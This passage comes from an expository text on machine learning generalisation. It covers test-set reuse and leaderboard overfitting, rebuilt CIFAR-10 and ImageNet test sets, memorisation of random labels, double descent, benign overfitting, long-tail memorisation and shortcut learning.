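| 10 | 5.5 points | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 71% | 50% |
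| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 96% | 50% |

After a thousand submissions, the vote's score is 21 points too high, almost three times the margin for fixed models. The participant submitted only 1,001 lists, but the margin has to cover every list they might have submitted if the scores had been different. Each random list can be kept or dropped, so there are 2ᵏ possible final votes. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in the formula turns the logarithm into a term proportional to k, so the margin grows as √(k/n).

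An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated 20,000 examples with 10,000 measurements each, all random noise, and labelled the examples by coin toss. They used half for training and held out the rest. The simulated analyst picked the 500 measurements that correlated most strongly with the labels in the training set, dropped those whose correlations did not hold in the held-out set, and combined the rest by vote into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, though the true accuracy of any classifier was 50%. The held-out score was misleading because the analyst had already used that set to select measurements.

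### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed limiting what each test reveals. The developer can use the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm named Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
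2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, plus a little random noise, return the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

In step 2, the developer learns only that the training accuracy is about right. Dwork and colleagues took the reason for adding noise from privacy research, where an algorithm is "differentially private" if changing any single record hardly changes the probability of any output. A developer who can learn almost nothing about individual test questions can't fit a model to them. The number of test questions needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of models tested, as it does for fixed models, multiplied by roughly the square root of the budget.

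With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout kept the simulated analyst from overfitting the held-out set. When the researchers gave 20 of the 10,000 measurements a weak connection to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings in these simulations were less strict than the proof requires.

The method works best for models that seldom overfit their training data. If a network gets 100% on its training examples and 90% on new ones, the gap exceeds a 4-point threshold every time, so each test uses up part of the budget. The developer would have to replace the training accuracy in step 1 with accuracy on a separate validation set. Some restriction of this kind is probably unavoidable because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² arbitrary questions when each can depend on the earlier answers.

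### The Ladder

Prediction competitions give participants a reason and an opportunity to overfit. Kaggle, the best-known host, divides the hidden test answers into a public part and a private part. Participants see their scores on the public part on a leaderboard throughout the competition, but the private part determines the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with nearly 2,000 participants to find signs of the Higgs boson in particle-collision data. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. It had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its performance curve had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

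The private ranking protects the choice of winner but doesn't make the public scores accurate. For that, Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, which uses a fixed step size η:

1. Compute the error of the new submission on the test set.
2. If it is lower than the best published error by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

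With steps of one percentage point, the published error can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. A short list of the submissions that changed the leaderboard, with their scores, therefore records its whole history. There are roughly (k/η)^(1/η) such histories, far fewer than 2ᵏ when k is large, and the logarithm of this count grows with ln k. The margin becomes proportional to √(ln(k/η) / (ηn)). Smaller steps widen this margin, while larger steps make the published score coarser. The best compromise gives an error of about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant.

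*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the way leaderboard scores are reported. With n test questions, this improved the bound on the scores' error from a rate of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). For 10,000 questions, these factors are 0.046 and 0.025, compared with 0.01 when all the models are fixed before any are tested.

Blum and Hardt simulated the random-list attack on 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. Kaggle's method gave a strongly inflated score to a submission that did no better than chance on the other 8,000. The error in the Ladder's score was no larger than expected for the luckiest of k random lists. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions. The top ten changed only by a few swaps that were not statistically significant.

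The protection is limited. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

The theory shows how much damage reusing a test set can do. To measure the damage in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs, trucks and ships. Accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower on the new images for a broad range of neural networks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the experiment to ImageNet,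 which has 1,000 categories and was the central benchmark of the deep-learning boom.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) describes new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The researchers repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

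| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
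| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |

A drop like this can have three causes: the developers fitted their models to the old test images, the new images are harder, or the new sample was unlucky. Recht and colleagues ruled out bad luck because the margin of error for 10,000 images is only about one point. To separate the other two causes, they compared models of different ages, since newer models came after more rounds of selection on the old images. If selection had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, and gains on the old images should have brought shrinking gains on the new ones.

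Models' leads on the old test images grew on the new ones. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so two models 10 points apart on the old images were about 11 points apart on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69. This comparison can't detect whether every model's old score was inflated by the same amount. But Fisher vectors, a method that predates the deep networks, lost 11.0 points on ImageNet, slightly more than the best network did, and equal inflation is hard to believe for methods with such different histories.

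Harder images explain the results better than reuse of the test set does. When the researchers built a test set from only the easiest of their new candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test set. Small differences in how people filter photographs had therefore lowered accuracy by as much as the field had raised it in about five years. This sensitivity to a slight distribution shift would not have shown up in a random split of the original images.

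### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's data allow a cleaner test, because a random split gives the public and private parts of each test set the same difficulty on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Participants saw only their public scores, so consistently higher public scores would indicate overfitting.

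In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the two scores rose together, close to one for one. In the other, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. The most popular of the 33 had over 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores still typically differed by less than about one point. The five competitions with large average gaps all had a flawed split or little independent test data. In one of them, about 4,000 test examples came from only seven people, which could cause the same problem as testing a model on several scans of each patient.

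A stricter statistical check found signs that reuse had affected scores. In several competitions, the gaps were larger than a random split should produce. They were most unusual among the top submissions and least among each team's first attempts. With very large test sets, however, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. They studied popular competitions on a platform that limits how often people can submit, so their results don't show that a small test set remains reliable under unlimited automated tuning.

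One explanation for the mild effects is that researchers behave somewhat like the Ladder, usually publishing a model only if it clearly beats the previous best. They also have little reason to combine random guesses, since improving a model on the training data works better.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found no overfitting from reuse on a rebuilt test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and points to the similarity between models as another explanation for this. Testing a thousand models that make nearly the same mistakes reveals much less about the hidden answers than testing a thousand independent guessers. Similarity also makes comparisons more precise. On 10,000 questions, the difference in score between two models with 80% accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points if their mistakes are independent, but about 0.2 points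 if one is right and the other wrong on only 5% of the questions.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle study, has since written a book on benchmarks. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he writes that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet despite statisticians' advice to lock them away, yet the field made real progress. His explanation is that benchmarks are useful for their rankings of models, which often hold on other data even though the scores don't.

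A change in a test's difficulty affects all the models, so much of the effect cancels out when people compare their scores. Hardt's most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made from noisy web images to match ImageNet's size but otherwise be as different from it as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

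This supports using a benchmark to choose a design, but not using its score to predict accuracy in a hospital or on a road. Small differences in score also mean little. The best ImageNet model fell to third place on the new images, but it had originally led the fourth-placed model by only 0.4 points, and the two had the same accuracy on the new images to one decimal place. Rankings also don't carry over to every task. *Datasets* notes that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, were competitive with neural networks on handwritten digits in the 1990s but clearly worse on ImageNet.

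Hardt thinks language models have weakened the case for rankings. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same data, while language models are trained on different and often undisclosed collections of text. A weaker model can rank higher because its training included more material like the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt propose giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it.

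Benchmarks that combine many tasks have another weakness. Suppose a benchmark ranks two models, A and B, by their average place on three tasks, and B leads because it beats A on two of them. If two weak models are then added that take the last two places on those tasks but finish between A and B on the third, B drops from second to fourth on the third task. A takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

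## 2017 to 2020: networks that memorise random labels and still generalise

Classical theory could not easily explain the networks that scored well on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. Many had more parameters than training examples and got almost every training example right. By the older rules of thumb, such a fit is no evidence that a network has learned the task. One possible explanation, which a simple experiment tested, was that gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a large network can express, so in practice the network can't fit just any set of answers.

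### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the same networks, with the same settings, on a standard image dataset and on a copy in which they had given every training image a random label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The random labels stayed fixed during training but had no connection to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising them.

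CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The researchers' main network for it, a small version of Google's Inception design, has 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per image. They also trained the full-sized Inception V3 on about 1.28 million ImageNet images. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
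|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | Random crops, weight decay | 100% | 89.1% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | Random crops, weight decay | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 99.8% | 9.9% |
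| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | True | Weight decay | 100% | 53.4% |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100% | 10.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | None | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.2% | 0.1% |
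| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | None | 95.2% | 0.1% |

Without regularisers, the small Inception network reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, but its test error was 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. Random labels took longer to fit, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and they started to converge sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because two random images differ more than two photographs of dogs do.

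When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network could therefore learn a pattern from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

Regularisers helped, but they didn't explain the difference between the two outcomes. Turning them all off lowered accuracy on new images by about 3 points for the small Inception network and 18 points for Inception V3, with most of the 18 due to the loss of data augmentation. Dropout and weight decay together didn't stop Inception V3 from fitting 91% of a million random labels. The small AlexNet was the one exception, failing to fit random labels once weight decay was on. The design of the network mattered more than any regulariser. The fully connected network has about as many parameters as the small Inception and also fitted its training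 set perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was 33 points lower.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any set of answers to n different inputs, where each input consists of d numbers.

1. Use d weights to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that no two inputs get the same one. Sort the inputs by this number.
2. Give each input its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that input's number. The unit is then off for all the lower inputs. This takes n thresholds.
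3. Set the n output weights one at a time, from the lowest input upwards. Each new weight corrects the answer for its own input and leaves the lower ones alone.

The resulting network is a lookup table. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, it needs about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

### What remained of the classical theory

The experiment contradicted the common statistical assumption that a learner able to fit anything will overfit unless something restrains it. The result is still consistent with the theorems because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a learner without the classical guarantee can still do well on the data it is given.

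But the guarantees became uninformative. Rademacher complexity, which is related to the VC dimension, measures how well a class of functions can match random yes-or-no labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For networks that fit random labels perfectly, it is about 1, so the resulting bound on the error is 100%. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a model can change when one training example changes, fail because this stability doesn't depend on the labels. It has the same value for the network with a 14% test error as for the one with 90%. A republished version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, concludes more generally that a quantity with the same value on real and randomised data can't be a good measure of generalisation.

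Noisy data also limit how tight a bound on the generalisation gap can be. If 5% of the answers in a task are random errors that no model can predict, a network with zero training error has a true error of at least 5%. Its generalisation gap is therefore at least 5 percentage points, and no valid bound can be lower, even with a billion examples. A held-out test has none of these problems, and it is the reason to believe that these networks generalise.

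### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks mostly don't start by memorising real data, even if they can store a whole dataset. They trained 100 networks from different starting points for a single pass through the data, then checked 1,000 of the examples. Nearly all the networks got certain real images right and certain others wrong. When the images were random pixels, every example was about equally hard. A lookup table has no easy or hard entries, so the networks must have been using patterns that some real images share and others don't.

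They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on a clean validation set peaked while the networks were still getting many training examples wrong, then fell as the networks fit the random labels. The learned function also became more complicated in this later phase, as changes too small for a person to notice could flip the network's answer on more and more images.

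The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to the way gradient descent adds up the influence of different examples. If 100 examples each push a parameter one unit in the same direction, the total is 100 units. If they push in random directions, most of the pushes cancel and the total is typically about 10. The network therefore learns shared patterns quickly and fits wrong labels only once its errors on those patterns are small. This also explains why early stopping protects against wrong labels. From 2022 onwards, however, researchers found that some small networks fit their training set first and learn the general rule much later.

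Arpit and colleagues also found a more specific role for regularisers than Zhang and colleagues had. Dropout in particular made networks much slower to fit random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real data.

The size of the dataset had a different effect on noise than on real data. With random inputs, the number of passes needed to fit the training set rose steeply as the set grew, but with real inputs it rose much less. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the reverse with image networks on CIFAR-10. The number of times a network had to see each example before reaching 95% training accuracy fell as the dataset grew, even with random labels. With n training images and a fixed batch size (the number of examples behind each update), it followed the formula

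presentations per example = a + b/n

Here b was about 75,000 for every kind of data, while a was about 10 for true labels and 35 for random ones. With random labels, this gives about 59 passes through the data for 3,125 images and 36 for all 50,000. Attri and Guth don't identify the cause. However, b/n passes through n examples is the same number of updates for every n, so part of the effect may be that training needs a fixed number of updates to get started, which takes fewer passes through a larger dataset. For random labels, the required network width grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so ten times as many images needed layers about 2.5 times as wide.

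### Memorising networks on unseen images

Attri and Guth also tested memorising networks on new images. They trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels. All 20 ended up giving the same answers for the training images, but they gave confident, conflicting answers for the test images. The networks' answers for any one test image were spread evenly over the ten categories.

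The memorising networks labelled new images differently, so they cannot all have been giving each image the label of the most similar training image under the same measure of similarity. The memorised labels determined the networks' outputs only on the training images, and random initialisation determined the rest. Networks trained on true labels disagreed far less on new images.

Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning sign, and checking for it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But models can also agree because they all learned the same wrong rule. For example, twenty models that had all learned "add 3" would give the same answer to every sum, and most of those answers would be wrong.

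### Double descent

According to the classical account of bias and variance, test error falls and then rises as a model becomes more flexible. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that if the model keeps growing, the error often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit all its training examples.

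A straight line shows why a model does worst when it has just enough parameters to fit its examples. A line has two parameters, so two examples determine it. If the inputs are 1.0 and 1.1, and the second answer is too high by 0.1, the only line that fits both examples has a slope that is wrong by 1, and its prediction at an input of 10 is off by 9. With a hundred examples, no line fits them all and the errors average out. With many more parameters than examples, there are many perfect fits, and training can produce one that doesn't need such extreme values.

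The threshold depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the model. Adding data to a fixed model can therefore push it towards the peak, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). The effect can be calculated exactly for a linear formula with d weights and n examples. Let the inputs be independent bell-curve numbers with variance 1, let the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and let the answers contain noise with variance σ². If training picks the smallest weights that fit best, the average squared error on new inputs, leaving out the noise in the new answers, is

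(1 − n/d) + σ² × n/(d − n − 1) when n is below d − 1

σ² × d/(n − d − 1) when n is above d + 1

The term 1 − n/d is the share of the rule that the examples don't yet determine, and it shrinks as n grows. The other terms are the error from fitting noise, which grows very large as n approaches d from either side. The table uses 100 weights and σ² = 0.04. Its last column closely approximates the results for the same model with optimally tuned weight decay.

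| Examples | Error without weight decay | Error with the best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 95 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 105 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A model that always answers zero has an error of 1. Increasing the training set from 80 examples to 95 therefore removes all the benefit of training, and the model needs more than 105 examples to recover. With weight decay, each increase in training data reduces the error.

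Deep networks show the same behaviour. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately made wrong, and finds a second descent with longer training as well as larger models. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes medium-sized networks that did worse when trained on more data for the same large number of passes. Wrong labels strengthen the effect, and early stopping weakens it.

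Researchers disagree about how much this effect matters in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, possibly because ordinary training already includes enough regularisation. It also questions whether the number of parameters is a good measure of a model's flexibility. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that the peak isn't universal. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back three decades and points out that it also occurs in linear models. A developer who sees error rise as data are added has reason to check the regularisation and the labels before blaming the new examples.

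### Benign overfitting

Double descent does not explain how a model can store wrong answers and still predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount how Peter Bartlett and colleagues analysed linear models that do this and called the phenomenon benign overfitting. Bartlett's group split the learned function into a simple part, which does the predicting, and a "spiky" part, which corrects the simple part at the training examples and is close to zero almost everywhere else.

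Some arithmetic shows how a spike can stay local. Suppose each input contains a few strong, useful features and D weak ones, each randomly +1 or −1. To change the answer to one training example by an amount e, training can add e/D times that example's pattern of weak features to the weights. All D features match for that example, so its answer changes by the full e. For a new input, about half the features match and half don't, and the leftover is typically about √D. The new answer therefore changes by only about e/√D. With n stored corrections of random sign, the total disturbance is about

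e × √(n/D)

This is 3% of e for 1,000 examples and a million weak features. With only 1,000 weak features, it is as large as e, and the overfitting is no longer benign.

Having many parameters isn't enough for benign overfitting. The rule must also depend on a few strong features, with many weak ones to absorb the errors. In the table above, all the inputs are equally strong, and a model with far more weights than examples learns almost nothing, because the useful signal is spread across the weights as thinly as the noise. Local errors can also do harm. With nearest-neighbour prediction and k = 1, a wrong label affects the whole region closer to that example than to any other, so if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, about 10% of the predictions on an otherwise easy task will be wrong too.

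Arpit and colleagues found a hint that fitting noise can be benign in real networks. When they added noise to a dataset of handwritten digits, they needed larger networks to reach the best validation accuracy than they did with the clean data. They suggested that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the digits.

### Simplicity as an explanation

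The most popular explanation of why training favours functions that generalise is simplicity bias, a tendency to find the simpler of the functions that fit the data. For linear models, a version of this can be proved. Gradient descent from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as it did with the ten sums. Belkin proposed that successful methods pick the smoothest function that fits, and others have proposed the one with the shortest description. On this view, larger models can do better because they can express more functions, so their simplest perfect fit may be simpler than any that a small model can express.

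Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation has a gap. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the size of a class of functions. The new accounts rely instead on a property of a single function, such as small weights, labelled "simplicity". The researchers know of no comparable theorem connecting such a property to accuracy on new data. Bounds based on compressing a trained network come closest, and some give useful numbers. But they are tight only if the functions that fit the data can be compressed in a language chosen beforehand, which depends on the task.

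Zhang and colleagues had already found a case where smaller weights did not mean lower test error. They classified handwritten digits with a method that provably returns the smallest weights that fit the training data, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first transformed the images with a standard filter, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved. The size of the weights is thus of little use for predicting test error without the right representation of the images.

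Several assumptions could explain why a bias towards simple patterns helps networks generalise. Simple patterns may be common in the world, though Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too broad to explain much. People may collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or the bias may suit only some tasks, in which case each success needs its own explanation. Experiments with noisy labels show that networks are biased towards patterns shared across examples, but those patterns can include shortcuts such as "add 3".

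### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Benign overfitting explains why storing odd examples may do no harm, but not why it would help. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a reason why it would. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into many narrow groups, such as one species seen from below in poor light. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Many groups therefore appear exactly once in a dataset, and the other photographs may give little clue to the right label for these single examples.

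Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one example from a particular group. If the group makes up about 1/n of all cases, memorising that example is worthwhile, because similar cases will turn up in use. If the example is an outlier that will never recur, memorising it gains nothing. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind it has, so it must either memorise both kinds or give up accuracy on the useful ones.

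In Feldman's model, the price of failing to fit an example that appears once is at least

τ = average of [α² × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ average of [α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a group and the averages run over the groups. This is the expected frequency of a group, given that it has appeared exactly once in n examples. Feldman worked it out for 50,000 groups in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and 50,000 examples. Each unfitted example then costs about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their group, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 points higher than the best possible, which is around 15% with ten equally common categories.

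More data doesn't remove the need to memorise as long as it keeps adding examples from rarer groups. Groups that used to appear once now appear several times, so a model can learn a pattern from them, but the rarer groups appear only once.

The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its group, the learner should store its label, which may be wrong but is the best guess available. Storing a mislabelled example is unnecessary, and can do harm, when the same group contains many correctly labelled ones.

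Training methods that limit memorisation should therefore reduce accuracy. Feldman points to differentially private training, which prevents a network from depending much on any single example. In one comparison, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy can drop most for rare groups.

### Measuring memorisation

Feldman also proposed a score for how far a training procedure memorises the label of example i:

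mem(i) = P(correct on i, with i in the training set) − P(correct on i, with i left out)

The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters. A typical cat photograph that networks recognise without training on it scores about 0. A cat labelled "truck" scores close to 1 if the network fits it, because no other example in the data supports that label. Averaged over the dataset, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is the accuracy on unseen examples, so the average score equals the expected generalisation gap.

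Computing the score directly would require retraining many times for every example, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) needed far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, and they calculated its score by comparing the two groups. The same runs also showed how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image.

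About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. This suggests that the memorised examples were not only noise, since removing noise should not have lowered accuracy. There was little memorisation on the simplest dataset, of handwritten digits, as the theory predicts when examples vary little and each category has many.

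The more specific prediction was that memorising a single image should help the model with a single rare case. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, covering 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs, the two images looked alike, often strikingly so.

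This is good evidence that useful memorisation exists, though the pairs account for a small part of the test set. Outliers and wrongly labelled examples also scored high. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, stresses that the score can't separate these from useful rare examples, since the network's answer for both depends on their having been in the training set. A network can generalise from a high-scoring example instead of only repeating the stored answer. If one photograph of a rare bird teaches it to recognise others of its kind, that photograph still gets a high score. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can also combine memorised rare cases to handle new mixtures of them.

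### When an exact fit hurts

The case for memorising is weakest when the labels are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that test error rose steadily as they corrupted more labels, and Arpit and colleagues found that networks lost validation accuracy while fitting the noise. Accuracy can also fall with ordinary ImageNet labels. Without regularisers, Inception V3 reached a test accuracy of 63.2%, then fell to 59.8% as it went on to fit nearly all the training data. The researchers used the test set to locate the peak, which slightly overstates it, but a loss of more than 3 percentage points is hard to call benign. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also warns that the proofs that memorisation is necessary rely on special settings and may not apply to typical datasets.

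*Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (Cheng and Barber, 2026) identifies when memorising helps or harms linear models with at least as many weights as examples. The result depends on the training error of the best possible predictor. If that error is far below the noise in the answers, good prediction requires memorising. If it is close to the noise, fitting the training data any more closely makes predictions worse.

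One measurement is enough to show the principle. Let the true value come from a bell curve with mean zero and variance V, and let the measurement y add noise with variance σ². The best guess at the true value is y × V/(V + σ²), which misses the measurement by y × σ²/(V + σ²). Since y has variance V + σ², the average squared miss, which is the training error, is

σ⁴/(V + σ²)

With V = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the best predictor's training error is 1% of the noise, so the predictor reproduces the data almost exactly. The training error rises to 50% of the noise when the noise variance is 1, and to 99% when the variance is 100.

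For other distributions of the true values, the training error of the best predictor lies between this figure and the one obtained by replacing V with a smaller number, 1/J. J is the Fisher information, which is large when the distribution has sharp peaks. Cheng and Barber use 1/J and V as thresholds for the noise variance, σ². When σ² is below 1/J, a predictor whose training error is above J × σ⁴ can't be optimal. When σ² is above V, a predictor whose training error is below σ² − V can't be optimal.

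The thresholds depend on how much is known about the rule in advance. If only its overall scale is known, 1/J and V are similar, and memorising is necessary at any low noise level. If the rule is known to involve only a few features, 1/J is close to zero and memorising is almost never necessary. With 100 examples and a rule that uses only 10 known features, the best predictor's training error is about 90% of the noise when the noise is low. Fitting the data much more closely than that makes predictions worse.

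This fits Feldman's distinction between a label that nothing else in the data can predict and one that many similar examples contradict. But between the two thresholds, the best degree of fit can rise and fall as the noise grows, and no simple rule is known. The results cover only linear models, so they don't show how closely an image network should fit a particular dataset. A clean validation set is still the practical way to decide that.

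## 2018 to 2020: models that learn an easier cue than the intended one

Memorising unusual examples does little harm if a network has learned the intended rule for everything else. But if it has learned a shortcut, those may be the only training examples that contradict it, and once the network memorises them, the training error no longer reveals the shortcut.

Suppose developers want a network to tell cows from camels and collect 500 photographs of each. The cows stand on grass and the camels on sand in all but 50 photographs, which show 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. A network can fit the whole set by classifying the animals by background and memorising the 50 exceptions. If memorising an exception changes the network's answer for that image only, the scores are as follows.

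| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 training images | 100% |
| New images with the same mix of backgrounds | about 95% |
| New images whose background is unrelated to the animal | about 50% |
| New images of cows on sand and camels on grass only | about 0% |

An ordinary held-out test is a random sample of the same collection, so the network that relies on the background would score about 95% on it. A network that recognised the animals by shape and misread one in twenty would score the same, but the two would differ in which images they got wrong. In about 50 of every 1,000 test images, the background would not match the animal, and the background network would fail on nearly all of these. Sorting the results by background would make this obvious, but people seldom sort by a feature they have no reason to suspect. If the background matched the animal in every photograph, the test would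 contain no such exceptions, and sorting would not reveal the problem.

### Rules that pass the ordinary test

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". Unlike an overfitted model, a model that has learned a shortcut does well on new data from the training distribution. It fails only when the distribution shifts, even in ways that should not matter to the task.

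Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fitted the training data: the shape, the location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images indicated that shape was the intended rule. They compare this to rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

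*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there can be a trade-off between a model's reliance on a shortcut and its error on new data from the same distribution as its training data, so reducing the reliance can increase the error. Developers who keep the model with the best held-out score may therefore be keeping the one that relies most on the shortcut.

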